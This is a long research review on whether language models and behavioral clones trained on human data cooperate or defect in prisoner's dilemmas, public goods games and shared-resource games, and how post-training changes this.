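No one appears to have published a count of how often training text describes or recommends cooperation and defection in social dilemmas, which would be the most direct evidence. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos come closest with their study of the base version of Llama 3 8B. They used a technique called the logit lens to estimate whether the model favored the word "Cooperate" or "Defect" after each of its 32 layers. It leaned toward "Cooperate" by the thirteenth layer and still did in its final output, so the leaning existed before any post-training. They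 suggest it comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human text, but they call this an interpretation, not a measured result.

The model may have learned only that "cooperate" is a favorable word, which would be little evidence of how people play. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the two labels with "Circle" and "Square", the three larger assistant models went from cooperating in every round to cooperating in 36–52% of rounds.

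### Telling copied defection from calculated defection

A model that copies people and one that calculates its own payoff should react differently to these changes:

| Change to the game | A model that copies people | A model that calculates its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| In a one-shot public goods game, the player learns what the others gave before deciding | Gives more when the others gave more | Gives nothing in every case |
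| The payoffs change, but defection still always pays more | Cooperates more when mutual cooperation gains more over mutual defection | Always defects |
| The players know which round is the last | Cooperates less in the last few rounds, but not never | Defects throughout if it expects its partner to calculate too; otherwise it may cooperate until near the end |

The history test works best in one-shot games, since in repeated games even a selfish player has reason to respond to its partner's moves. Researchers also need to control the partner's moves, not just how many the model can see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every length. If its partners never defected, that result can't show how the model would respond to defection.

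Bin Tareaf used a more controlled method in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. He gave each model a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, to find the offer at which it began to accept. A model shown a similar series of contributions by other players would face the same task Fischbacher and Gächter gave their students.

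The payoff test is more revealing if the researcher changes the game so that cooperating always earns more. A model that chooses by calculating its payoffs should then cooperate in every round. Bin Tareaf tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma changed in this way. The model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, even though defecting earned it less. It had probably learned that players defect at the end of such games, but it could have learned this from descriptions of experiments or from game theory texts as easily as from records of play. Bin Tareaf also changed the cover story, the names of the actions and the numbers, which makes it harder for a model to rely on having read about the game.

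Defection in an announced last round is weaker evidence, because both kinds of model should defect more often then. Affonso found that some models defected throughout, some cooperated throughout, and some defected only in the last round. The last pattern could come from calculation, but also from a clone that always takes the most likely action. If people cooperate 15% of the time in the last round and more than half the time in each earlier round, such a clone will cooperate in every round except the last. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to sample the model's moves or look at its probabilities.

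Comparing models that reason at length before answering with models that don't may also help, since reasoning gives a model more opportunity to calculate. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o, which cooperated 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The models may differ in ways other than reasoning, so this result is only suggestive.

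All of these tests work only if a model responds to the game and not to incidental features of the prompt. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in another Qwen3 model. People's cooperation rates differed by about 20 points across the payoffs that Gächter and colleagues tried, so a researcher who doesn't also vary the order could easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of payoffs.

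## Do agents trained on records of human play defect as the players did?

In the most thorough test so far, agents trained on records of human play defected as the players did. The agents were neural networks trained on people's choices in a shared-resource game. They exhausted the resource under the rules that led people to exhaust it, and sustained it under better rules. Two other projects trained models on large records of human choices, but it is doubtful that the first project's method counts as imitation, and the second listed no social dilemmas among its experiments.

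### A pool that players must refill

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four people a common pool of 200 units. Each round, a computer program divided the pool among the players, and each player decided how much of their share to return and kept the rest. The program multiplied the returned units by 1.4 and put them back into the pool, which could hold at most 200. If the pool reached zero, it could not recover.

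When the pool is full and the program divides it equally, each player receives 50 units. If everyone returns 35.7 and keeps 14.3, the pool fills up again, so a group can go on forever if its members keep about 29% of what they get. A player who keeps more earns more now but leaves a smaller pool for later rounds. The games lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this. They received money for what they had kept up to a randomly chosen round, so they had to play as if the game could end at any time.

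The program's rule for dividing the pool had one adjustable setting, *w*. If *R* is the size of the pool, a player's share was

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's last return ÷ all four players' last returns).

Everyone gets an equal share when *w* = 1, while shares are proportional to what each player returned in the previous round when *w* = 0. Koster and colleagues also tested a mixed rule, with *w* = 0.5. Forty groups played under each rule, and shares were always equal in the first round.

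The setting determines who pays for a defection. Suppose three players return 35.7 units each and the fourth keeps all 50. The pool then falls from 200 to 150. The table gives the next round's shares, followed by the results from the real groups:

| Rule | Defector's next share | Next share of each other player | Games with all four players active in round 40 | Games with at least one player active in round 40 |
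|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37.5 | 37.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 18.75 | 43.75 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 0 | 50 | 0% | 60% |

Under the equal rule, the other three players bear most of the loss, and nearly all groups emptied the pool. Each unit a player returns adds 1.4 units to a pool that isn't full, and the player gets a quarter of that, 0.35 units, in the next round. This is close to the 0.4 tokens a contributor gets back in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, where contributions also collapse. Under the mixed rule, the player gets back 0.875 units, so the player still loses something in the short run by returning a unit, but much less.

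The proportional rule gives back the full 1.4 units, so below the cap the game is hardly a social dilemma. Even so, no group under this rule still had all four players at the end. A player who returned nothing even once received nothing after that. Smaller differences also compound, because each player's share depends on their last return, which depended on the share before that. If one player always returns 70% and another 75%, by round 40 the first gets about 7% as much as the second. Players could return only whole units, so anyone whose share fell below 1 was out of the game. Many games therefore ended with a single player, who had no one left to exploit.

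### Clones of the players

Koster and colleagues trained behavioral clones on 537 games they had already collected from other people, who played under random allocation, many settings of *w*, and early versions of an AI planner. Each clone was a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one round to the next. It received the same information as a player (the four shares in the current round, the four returns in the last round and the size of the pool) and predicted what fraction of their share the player would return. Training minimized log loss and gave no reward for earning units or keeping the pool full.

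Groups of four clones then played under the same rules as the people in the experiment. Koster and colleagues compared the clones' games with the human games on total earnings, inequality, the average number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The results fell largely in the same range on all four measures. When the clones played under equal sharing, the pool usually collapsed quickly, as it did with people. Proportional sharing usually left one or a few players with everything.

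This is good evidence that the clones had inherited people's defection, although Koster and colleagues present the match mainly as overlapping plots rather than as an error rate. Selection as well as imitation shaped the clones. Of the many versions saved during training, Koster and colleagues kept four that produced high earnings under the hand-designed rules and low earnings under random allocation. Choosing versions partly by their earnings could have made the clones more cooperative than a typical version.

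Each clone also picked a random amount within the range of returns it predicted was most likely, rather than sampling from all of its predictions. As the previous section explained, always taking the most likely option can exaggerate whatever most people do. This seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because a player's earlier returns made the next one fairly easy to predict.

The same clones could do much better under different rules, without being retrained. In longer simulations, their games lasted an average of 32 rounds with equal sharing, 105 with proportional sharing and 271 with an AI planner that Koster and colleagues had trained to divide the pool, though durations varied widely from game to game. So a clone of these players has no single rate of defection. It has learned how people respond to circumstances, and we can't infer much from a test under one rule about how cooperative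 it will be under another.

### The planner and real people

Koster and colleagues trained the planner, a second neural network, by reinforcement learning to maximize the players' total earnings over 40 rounds. They trained it only with clones, so its performance with people was a demanding test of how lifelike the clones were. If the clones had responded to generous or harsh treatment in ways that people don't, the planner could have learned to exploit those differences and then failed with people.

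Forty new groups of people played under the planner, and they earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three simple rules. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same) of just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The planner had less of an advantage in keeping everyone in the game. At least one player lasted to the end in 65% of its games. All four did in about 36% of its games, compared with 30% under the mixed rule, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly between the planner and the mixed rule.

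The planner treated defectors differently than any of the simple rules did. When a player returned too little, it often gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that brought them back in. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled. An earlier DeepMind planner, "Democratic AI" (2022), was designed to win players' votes in a public goods game with a fixed pool. According to Koster and colleagues, a similar mix of redistribution and sanctions won votes there.

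Koster and colleagues then tried to capture the planner's behavior in a rule that people could understand. They kept the original formula but let *w* depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup>.

When the pool is 90% full, *w* is only about 0.1, so the division is almost proportional. At 97% it is about 0.5, and when the pool is full the shares are equal. The clones had not been trained on this rule, but in simulations with them it did about as well as the planner. Real groups under the rule also earned about as much as groups under the planner, and more than groups under the proportional rule. This match is stronger evidence than the one under the three original rules, because those were close to what the clones had been trained on.

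People preferred the simple rule to the planner, rating the rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. A new planner, trained on clones that had learned from 990 games, later produced somewhat higher earnings than the simple rule but distributed them less equally.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, under either the new planner or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. The proportional groups were told in their instructions that the pool would shrink if everyone kept more than 29%, so unlike the players in Jusup and colleagues' forest experiment, they knew how much they could safely take.

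The clones learned only from this game, so their accuracy isn't direct evidence about other dilemmas. All the players were from the United Kingdom or the United States, and Koster and colleagues left out the roughly 10% of games in which someone dropped out. People who quit might have played differently from those who stayed.

### Learners rewarded for matching people

Lin and colleagues tried to reproduce human play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gathered 168,386 decisions from published experiments, including those of Dal Bó and Fréchette, and prepared them much as Nay and Vorobeychik did for their 2016 study *Predicting human cooperation*. They kept the 8,257 sequences of play that had a full history, and used 8,000 for training and the other 257 for testing. In the test sequences, people's cooperation rate fell slowly from around 70% to around 40%.

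Lin and colleagues compared three kinds of learner:

- Multi-armed bandits keep track of how well each action has done so far and ignore what the partner did. Two of them, called UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, followed the human decline most closely.
- Contextual bandits also take account of recent moves. Most of them settled on a fixed rate of cooperation.
- Reinforcement learners take account of recent moves and of how the present choice may affect later rewards. All of them learned to defect steadily.

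It's hard to read the last result as an AI system picking up human defection and taking it to an extreme. As the previous section showed, rewarding a learner for matching people's choices favors always making the more common choice. So although this training aimed at imitation, it didn't push the learners to cooperate as often as people do.

Even a learner that always made the more common choice should have cooperated in the early rounds, when about 70% of people did. The reinforcement learners defected in those rounds too, so they copied people poorly even by the standard that Lin and colleagues trained them on. Their defection is probably due more to how these algorithms learn than to how the people in the data played. It also can't simply be attributed to the temptation to earn more, because training rewarded them for matching people, not for earning the game's payoffs.

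The two successful bandits are not convincing copies of people either. Learners that ignore context fitted best, so Lin and colleagues suggest that people may not consider context when they play. That would contradict a good deal of evidence that people cooperate more with partners who cooperate. These learners may have fitted best because Lin and colleagues compared cooperation rates over the rounds, which a learner can match while ignoring its partner.

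Lin and colleagues also warn that the fairly low prediction errors of two of their algorithms, EXP3 and EXP4, are misleading. Both had learned nothing and were choosing at random, but their errors were low because a constant 50% is never far from a curve that falls from 70% to 40%.

### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

A clone like Koster and colleagues' can play only one game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, to predict people's behavior in any experiment that can be put into words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each text in the collection contains an experiment's instructions and everything that one participant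 saw and did. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, so this is behavioral cloning applied to a language model.

Psych-101 appears to contain no social dilemmas. An earlier version of *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 types of task, such as memory tests, gambling games and sorting objects into categories. In almost all of them, people make decisions that affect only themselves. In the published article, the researchers say they hope to add economic games, among other kinds of experiment. So if Centaur defects in a prisoner's dilemma, it hasn't learned to do so from records of people playing one. The defection would have to come from the text that Llama was trained on, or carry over from how people choose in other tasks.

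Centaur predicts people well in the kinds of experiment it was trained on. For participants whose data Binz and colleagues had held back, its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it about 56%. Centaur also beat specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

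Two of the tests involved economic games. One used an existing experiment in which participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in four such games. The agent's moves had the same overall statistics as people's. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time but the agent's only 35% of the time, and the original participants had shown a similar difference. So Centaur seems to have learned something about which patterns of play are human, although in this test it only predicted moves and didn't play the games itself.

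The other test used games from a study of repeated play with language models, which were not in Psych-101, so Centaur had to generalize. Binz and colleagues report that it captured people's choices in these games and several other new kinds of experiment, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently. The score measures how well a model predicts each choice given the person's actual choices up to that point, so it doesn't show whether Centaur's own cooperation would decline over a whole game as people's does.

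Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in a few other tasks. In one, it chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. It earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar option to a similar degree. In another, it reproduced several distinct styles of learning found among participants, not only the average. These results are encouraging, but neither task has another player whose reactions could magnify a small error.

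Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested Centaur on experiments it had not been trained on, taken from a larger collection called Psych-201. Centaur's predictions improved by an average of *d* = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), where *d* is the improvement divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

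That is a real gain, especially since the same paper finds that turning a base model into an assistant usually makes its predictions of people worse. But the average covers many kinds of experiment, so the improvement in social dilemmas could be much larger or absent. Psych-201 probably includes some of the records that Psych-101 lacked, since the paper cites a large study of punishment in public goods games and two researchers from that study helped to build the new collection. This may make future versions easier to judge.

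### Is good prediction enough?

Many psychologists doubt that we can learn much from Centaur about how people think. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that predicting behavior successfully does not amount to explaining it. They also report that the model behaves in highly implausible ways when they make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions.

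Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind should rule some behavior out. No serious theory of memory, for example, would allow people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the training data. Given the right data, it could also learn a pattern in which people in a social dilemma cooperate more each time a partner exploits them. A model that can fit any pattern doesn't explain why people show one and not another.

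Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur reads written versions of experiments that people may have done with pictures or under time pressure, and that nobody has given people the written versions for comparison. This objection matters less for social dilemmas than for most psychology experiments, because a prisoner's dilemma on a screen is mostly text and numbers.

There is some direct evidence that Centaur can predict people's behavior well without working as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) checked it for four features of how people carry out one standard decision task and found that it lacked three. Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model, predicted people almost as well as Centaur, and the difference was not statistically significant. Separately, Musslick (2025) objects that the evidence for Centaur is mostly about predicting behavior rather than generating it.

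The main reply is that a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of how participants chose. In its description, people picked the product with more positive ratings and broke ties with the most reliable expert's rating. This simple account predicted choices better than the original study's explanations, but not as well as Centaur.

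Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted but the simple account had missed. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people were weighing the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability, rather than using one only to break ties. Once they changed the account to reflect this, it fitted as well as Centaur did (71.7 compared with 72.5, where lower is better) and was still simple enough to understand. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) also treats models of this kind as a way to reach better explanations.

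The reply is partly convincing, but by its own account the explanation comes from the researchers' further work, not from Centaur itself. A model can also inherit defection without explaining it. Koster and colleagues' clones contain no theory of why people free-ride, but they still emptied the pool. The objection matters for predicting what a clone will do in a new situation. Those clones correctly predicted how people would respond to a new way of dividing the pool, but the game was otherwise the same. If the players could also talk to each other or vote on the rules, the records the clones were trained on would offer little guidance, while someone who knew why people had stopped returning units could at least make a reasoned guess.

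## What happens to cooperation when a text-trained model is turned into an assistant?

Some developers publish a base model along with the assistant they made from it. Comparing the two helps show what the model learned from human text and what post-training added. Three studies made this comparison in 2026. Two found that base models generally predict people's choices better than assistants do, although assistants did better on one-shot games in one of them. In the third, models played against copies of themselves and cooperated less on average after post-training, though this didn't hold for every model or game.

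### Predicting people's choices

Shapira and colleagues collected 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an assistant from the same developer, and tested the models on 10,050 choices that people had made in repeated games. In some games, people bargained over a sum of money, negotiated a price or decided whether to believe a seller. In others, they played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 195 people made 1,950 of the choices. GPT-4 chose their opponents' moves, but the players knew only that they might face a person or a machine.

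For each choice, a model received the rules and the history so far. Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer, such as "accept" or "reject", and calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices. They counted the model with the higher correlation in each pair as the winner. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or in which both had correlations below 0.3.

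| Games | Base model won | Assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Believing a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |

The base models' advantage didn't come from the prompt format. They still won about five times as often when both models received the same plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the assistants had learned.

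The base models' advantage depended on having earlier rounds to read. In the prisoner's dilemma, assistants won 20 of 32 comparisons for the first three rounds, a lead that could be chance. Base models won 93 of 116 for rounds four to seven and 92 of 119 for the last three. The change was clearer in bargaining, where assistants won 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 after it.

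The one-shot results come from a separate collection of 2,416 games and about 93,000 choices. Assistants predicted people's choices better than base models did in all 12 types of game, including social dilemmas. Their predictions also correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for base models. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models normative, meaning better at predicting what people should do than what they actually do. The two often coincide in simple one-shot games, but less so in long games, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

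The one-shot result is less secure than the win count suggests. An appendix lists every model's correlation with people's choices in these games, and all are between −0.13 and 0.16. If those figures are right, both kinds of model predicted people's choices poorly. If the 0.3 threshold also applied to these games, no pair would have passed it. The repeated-game results don't have this problem.

"Normative" also covers two standards that conflict in a social dilemma. The equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but the people who rate an assistant's answers may well prefer cooperation. A higher correlation also doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates cooperation, because adding 30 percentage points to its prediction for every round would leave the correlation unchanged.

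Binz and colleagues made a broader comparison using Psych-201, their collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured log loss, which does penalize a model for getting the level wrong. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families almost always predicted people's responses less well after post-training. The average decline in fit was *d* = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images, all below the usual threshold for a small effect.

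The gap has also grown across instruction-following Qwen models, from 0.02 in version 2 to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. Meanwhile, the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

One possible reason assistants predict people's choices less well is that they put too much probability on one answer, which raises their log loss whenever people choose another. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also picked people's most likely answer less often, and overconfidence alone wouldn't cause that. Post-training can improve predictions, though. Centaur, which was trained on records of human choices, predicted people better than the model it started from.

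The loss of fit appeared in every domain and was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Psych-201 includes a public goods game and repeated two-player games, but Binz and colleagues report results only for broad domains, such as economic games as a whole, so the size of the loss in social dilemmas alone remains unclear.

### How rewards change a model's choices

Shapira and colleagues explain their results partly by reward tilting, a mathematical account of what training on rewards does. Developers usually want a model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started. A common objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the average reward. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed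 as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

With only two actions, the formula is easy to derive. Suppose the starting model cooperates with probability *p*, the new model cooperates with probability *q*, and cooperation earns *A* more reward than defection. Apart from a constant, the objective is

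*qA* − β[*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

Setting its derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × exp(*A*/β).

So training multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(*A*/β). If the starting model cooperates 40% of the time, its odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. With a reward advantage of *A* = 1 and β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.39. The new odds are 4.93, so the trained model cooperates 83% of the time. With the same reward advantage, the rate rises only to 52% under a stronger penalty (β = 2) but exceeds 99.9% under a weaker one (β = 0.1). If raters preferred defection by the same margin, training with β = 0.5 would lower cooperation to 8%.

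Under this formula, defection learned from human text becomes rarer but never disappears, because its new probability is the old one times a positive number. A small β also removes most of the variation among answers, including behavior that is common among people. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the suppressed behavior includes retaliation, which raters wouldn't endorse but which matters in long games. Their tests are consistent with this, but they didn't measure what the reward models in their 120 pairs favored.

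The formula describes an ideal that training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. The formula also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which imitates demonstrations and uses no reward. But it does imply that if raters like cooperative answers, training on their preferences should make a model cooperate more.

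### Models playing copies of themselves

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, tested how models play at each stage of training. They took seven families of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared three versions from each:

- the base model;
- a version trained on demonstrations;
- a version with further training on preferences or other rewards.

Four of the seven families used direct preference optimization for the last step. This method learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but has the same ideal solution as the formula above.

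Copies of the same model version played each other for 200 rounds. According to the prompt, the chance of another round was 99% and the goal was to earn the most points in the long run. The model wrote a rationale before every choice. It could see up to the last two rounds in some runs and up to the last forty in others.

Three of the seven games closely resemble those in the previous sections. In the public goods game, three or five players each keep one unit or contribute it, and every contributed unit returns between 0.4 and 0.8 units to each player. In the resource game, three players each take a little or a lot, and each unit is worth less the more they take in total. Unlike Piatti and colleagues' lake, this resource resets every round, so it can't collapse. In the donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit each of the other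 two.

With forty visible rounds, the seven families had the following average cooperation rates. The ranges cover four payoff settings for each game.

| Game | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Resource | 62–68% | 27–33% | 20–26% |
| Donation | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |

In the public goods and donation games, every act of cooperation adds to the group's total, so the post-trained groups also earned less.

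The averages conceal very different models. These are the public goods rates for each family, averaged over the four payoff settings:

| Base model (and post-trained versions, if the name differs) | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 48% | 54% | 89% |
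| InternLM2 7B | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B (Nemotron-Cascade) | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10% | 7% | 13% |

The average fall in contributions comes entirely from the three families whose base models contributed almost every time. In the other four, contributions rose from an average of 28% to 47%, although the change in OLMo is too small to mean much. Cooperation fell in more families in the other two games. In the resource game, it ended below the base model's rate in all seven families, though only slightly in Nemotron-Cascade. In the donation game, it did so in six, but OLMo had hardly donated to begin with.

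Even a single model's cooperation rate can depend heavily on how the game presents the same choice. When each contributed unit returned 0.5 to every player, Zephyr contributed 90% of the time, averaged equally over groups of three and five, so its rate in groups of three must have been at least 80%. In those groups, a player loses 0.5 on each unit contributed and the other two gain 1 in total, twice the loss. Zephyr donated only 14% of the time in a donation game where the recipient also gained twice what the donor lost. Its base model cooperated about half the time in both games.

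Post-training also changed how models responded to a longer history. Across the six games with two actions, showing models forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models trained on demonstrations and 11 points in those further trained on preferences or rewards. Cooperation fell in all 14 post-trained versions, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more with the longer history. *The Memory Curse* had reported that longer histories can reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues add that most of the effect appears once a model has learned from demonstrations.

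In one-shot games, the versions that had gone through the last stage of training, on preferences or rewards, cooperated 9 points more than the demonstration-trained versions in the public goods game and 3 points more in the resource game, but 2 points less in the donation game. In repeated play with forty visible rounds, they cooperated less in all three games, by 1, 7 and 4 points respectively. These averages are only a rough guide because the differences varied widely between model families.

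In one-shot play, averaged over five games, Nemotron-Cascade cooperated 55% of the time as a base model, 40% after training on demonstrations and 56% after preference training. In repeated play with forty visible rounds, the rates were 46%, 45% and 39%.

### Why did repeated play move the other way?

Training on rewards can't explain most of the fall in cooperation, because most of it happened earlier. In the public goods game, average contributions dropped from 58% to 38% after the models were trained on demonstrations, then barely changed during the reward training that followed. Demonstrations mostly show how to answer a single request well, and few if any are likely to show how to keep a group cooperating for 200 rounds. Whatever the models learned from them about such games was probably a side effect.

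Preference training also usually rewards single answers. A rater who sees one answer can reward a cooperative opening move, but this may have little effect on what the model does many rounds later, after a partner has defected. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the tilting formula for a whole sequence of steps, where the reward depends on everything that happened. Training of that kind could favor sustained cooperation.

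A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose preference training leaves a model cooperating 83% of the time after its partner cooperated but only 5% of the time after its partner defected. Against a partner that copies the model's last move, its long-run cooperation rate is

0.05 / (1 − 0.83 + 0.05) = 23%.

The model would look cooperative in a one-shot test but defect in most rounds of a long game. Copies of the model would reinforce each other's defections.

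Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of feedback. They asked post-trained models for the next choice in saved public goods games, sometimes with the records hidden. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, showing the records lowered contributions from about 58% to 42% in demonstration-trained models and from 63% to 41% in the versions with further training.

Showing the records also lowered contributions in an announced last round, by 16 and 12 points, though results varied widely between families. A player who considered only its own earnings would give nothing in the last round, whatever had happened before. With the records visible, the models still gave about 35% of the time, and their choices depended on what others had done. They behaved more like conditional cooperators than like players following the dominance argument.

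The models' low cooperation rates in repeated play weren't good long-run planning either, because cooperating could have earned them more under their own stated goal. In a group of three where each contribution returns 0.6 to every player, full cooperation earns each player 1.8 a round. A player who defects gets 2.2 in that round, but only 1 in each later round if the others then stop contributing. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one third, and the models were told it was 99%.

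Written reasoning may also have contributed. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the assistant version of Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its choice, but defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step first. All the models in Liu and colleagues' study wrote a rationale, but the post-trained ones may have been better at basing a choice on it. They did respond more to the payoffs. When the return on a contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4, their contributions fell by about 10 points, compared with 3 points for base models.

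Further post-training can increase cooperation. After Nemotron-Cascade's preference training, its developers used reinforcement learning to make it better at following instructions. Across five games, this raised its cooperation from 39% to 53% with forty visible rounds, and from 56% to 67% in one-shot play. After this training, the model's choices also barely changed when the payoffs did. Further training in mathematics, programming and software repair left cooperation with forty visible rounds at 52% to 54%.

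### Does human text make models cooperative?

A base model could produce these averages by choosing a cooperative label for reasons unrelated to the game, so the averages don't show that models learn cooperation from human text and that post-training then weakens it. Base models' contributions hardly changed when the return on a contribution halved, and their donations didn't fall at all when the benefit to others shrank by more than half. People contribute more when the return is higher, so a good copy of people should respond to such changes.

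The Mistral base model's choices looked close to random. It contributed 48% or 49% of the time at every return, donated 47% to 50% of the time, and volunteered about half the time in a game where the group needs only one volunteer. A rate near 50% may mean only that a model has no preference between two labels.

The SmolLM2 base model showed the opposite pattern, choosing the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five games where every player had the same two options. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount, and whoever names less gets a bonus at the other's expense, though both do best together by claiming the maximum. A generous player would claim a lot, but SmolLM2 made nearly the lowest claims allowed. Its choices look more like the result of a fixed rule, such as always taking the option listed first, than generosity. Bin Tareaf's results show that the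 order of the options can strongly affect a model.

Base models may also continue whatever pattern is in their input. This would help them predict people, who often repeat their moves. But when a base model plays against copies of itself, the only pattern comes from the models' own moves, so a slight initial preference for one option could last the whole game. This would explain how base models can predict people well in Shapira and colleagues' tests and still play so unlike people, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

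Unlike some other base models, OLMo 3 responded to the payoffs, volunteering 83% of the time when the cost was low and 30% when it was nearly as large as the benefit. In the public goods game, it contributed only 10% of the time, while three other base models almost always contributed. All seven models learned largely from human-written text, so training on such text doesn't lead to any one rate of cooperation.

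A leaning toward cooperation also appears inside some assistants. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated which action two Llama 3 assistants favored after each layer. In the 8B model, the probability of cooperation reached 95% near the end of the network but fell to 39% at the last layer. In the 70B model, it ended at 82%. Both models had been through post-training, so these figures can't show whether the leaning came from human text. The leaning also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it may be a preference for a word rather than for helping others.

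The post-trained models' average contributions of 31% to 42% were close to the 37.7% that Zelmer found for people, but this doesn't show that the models copy people well. Those averages combine model families that contributed anywhere from 4% to 89% of the time. The models also played games of 200 rounds with an uncertain end, which few people in Zelmer's experiments would have played.

All of these comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developers of the strongest assistants don't publish the base models behind them. Model size could matter, since the base models' advantage in correlation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game grew from 0.04 among the smallest models to 0.11 among the largest. Liu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether cooperation would fall more, less or not at all in the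 assistants most people use.

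## Do finished language models cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games?

Some finished language models cooperate far more often than people do, while others hardly ever cooperate, and most react differently to other players than people do. In the widest comparison, Affonso (April 2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the ten games that tested cooperation, average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

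Those ten games were four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared-resource game, a game about splitting a restaurant bill and one about going to a bar that may be crowded. The figures cover all ten, although one of Affonso's charts labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. The models knew how many rounds they would play, usually ten, and saw everything that had happened so far. Affonso named the actions with neutral letters and shuffled their order every round, so a bias toward the word "cooperate" or toward the first option can't explain the differences.

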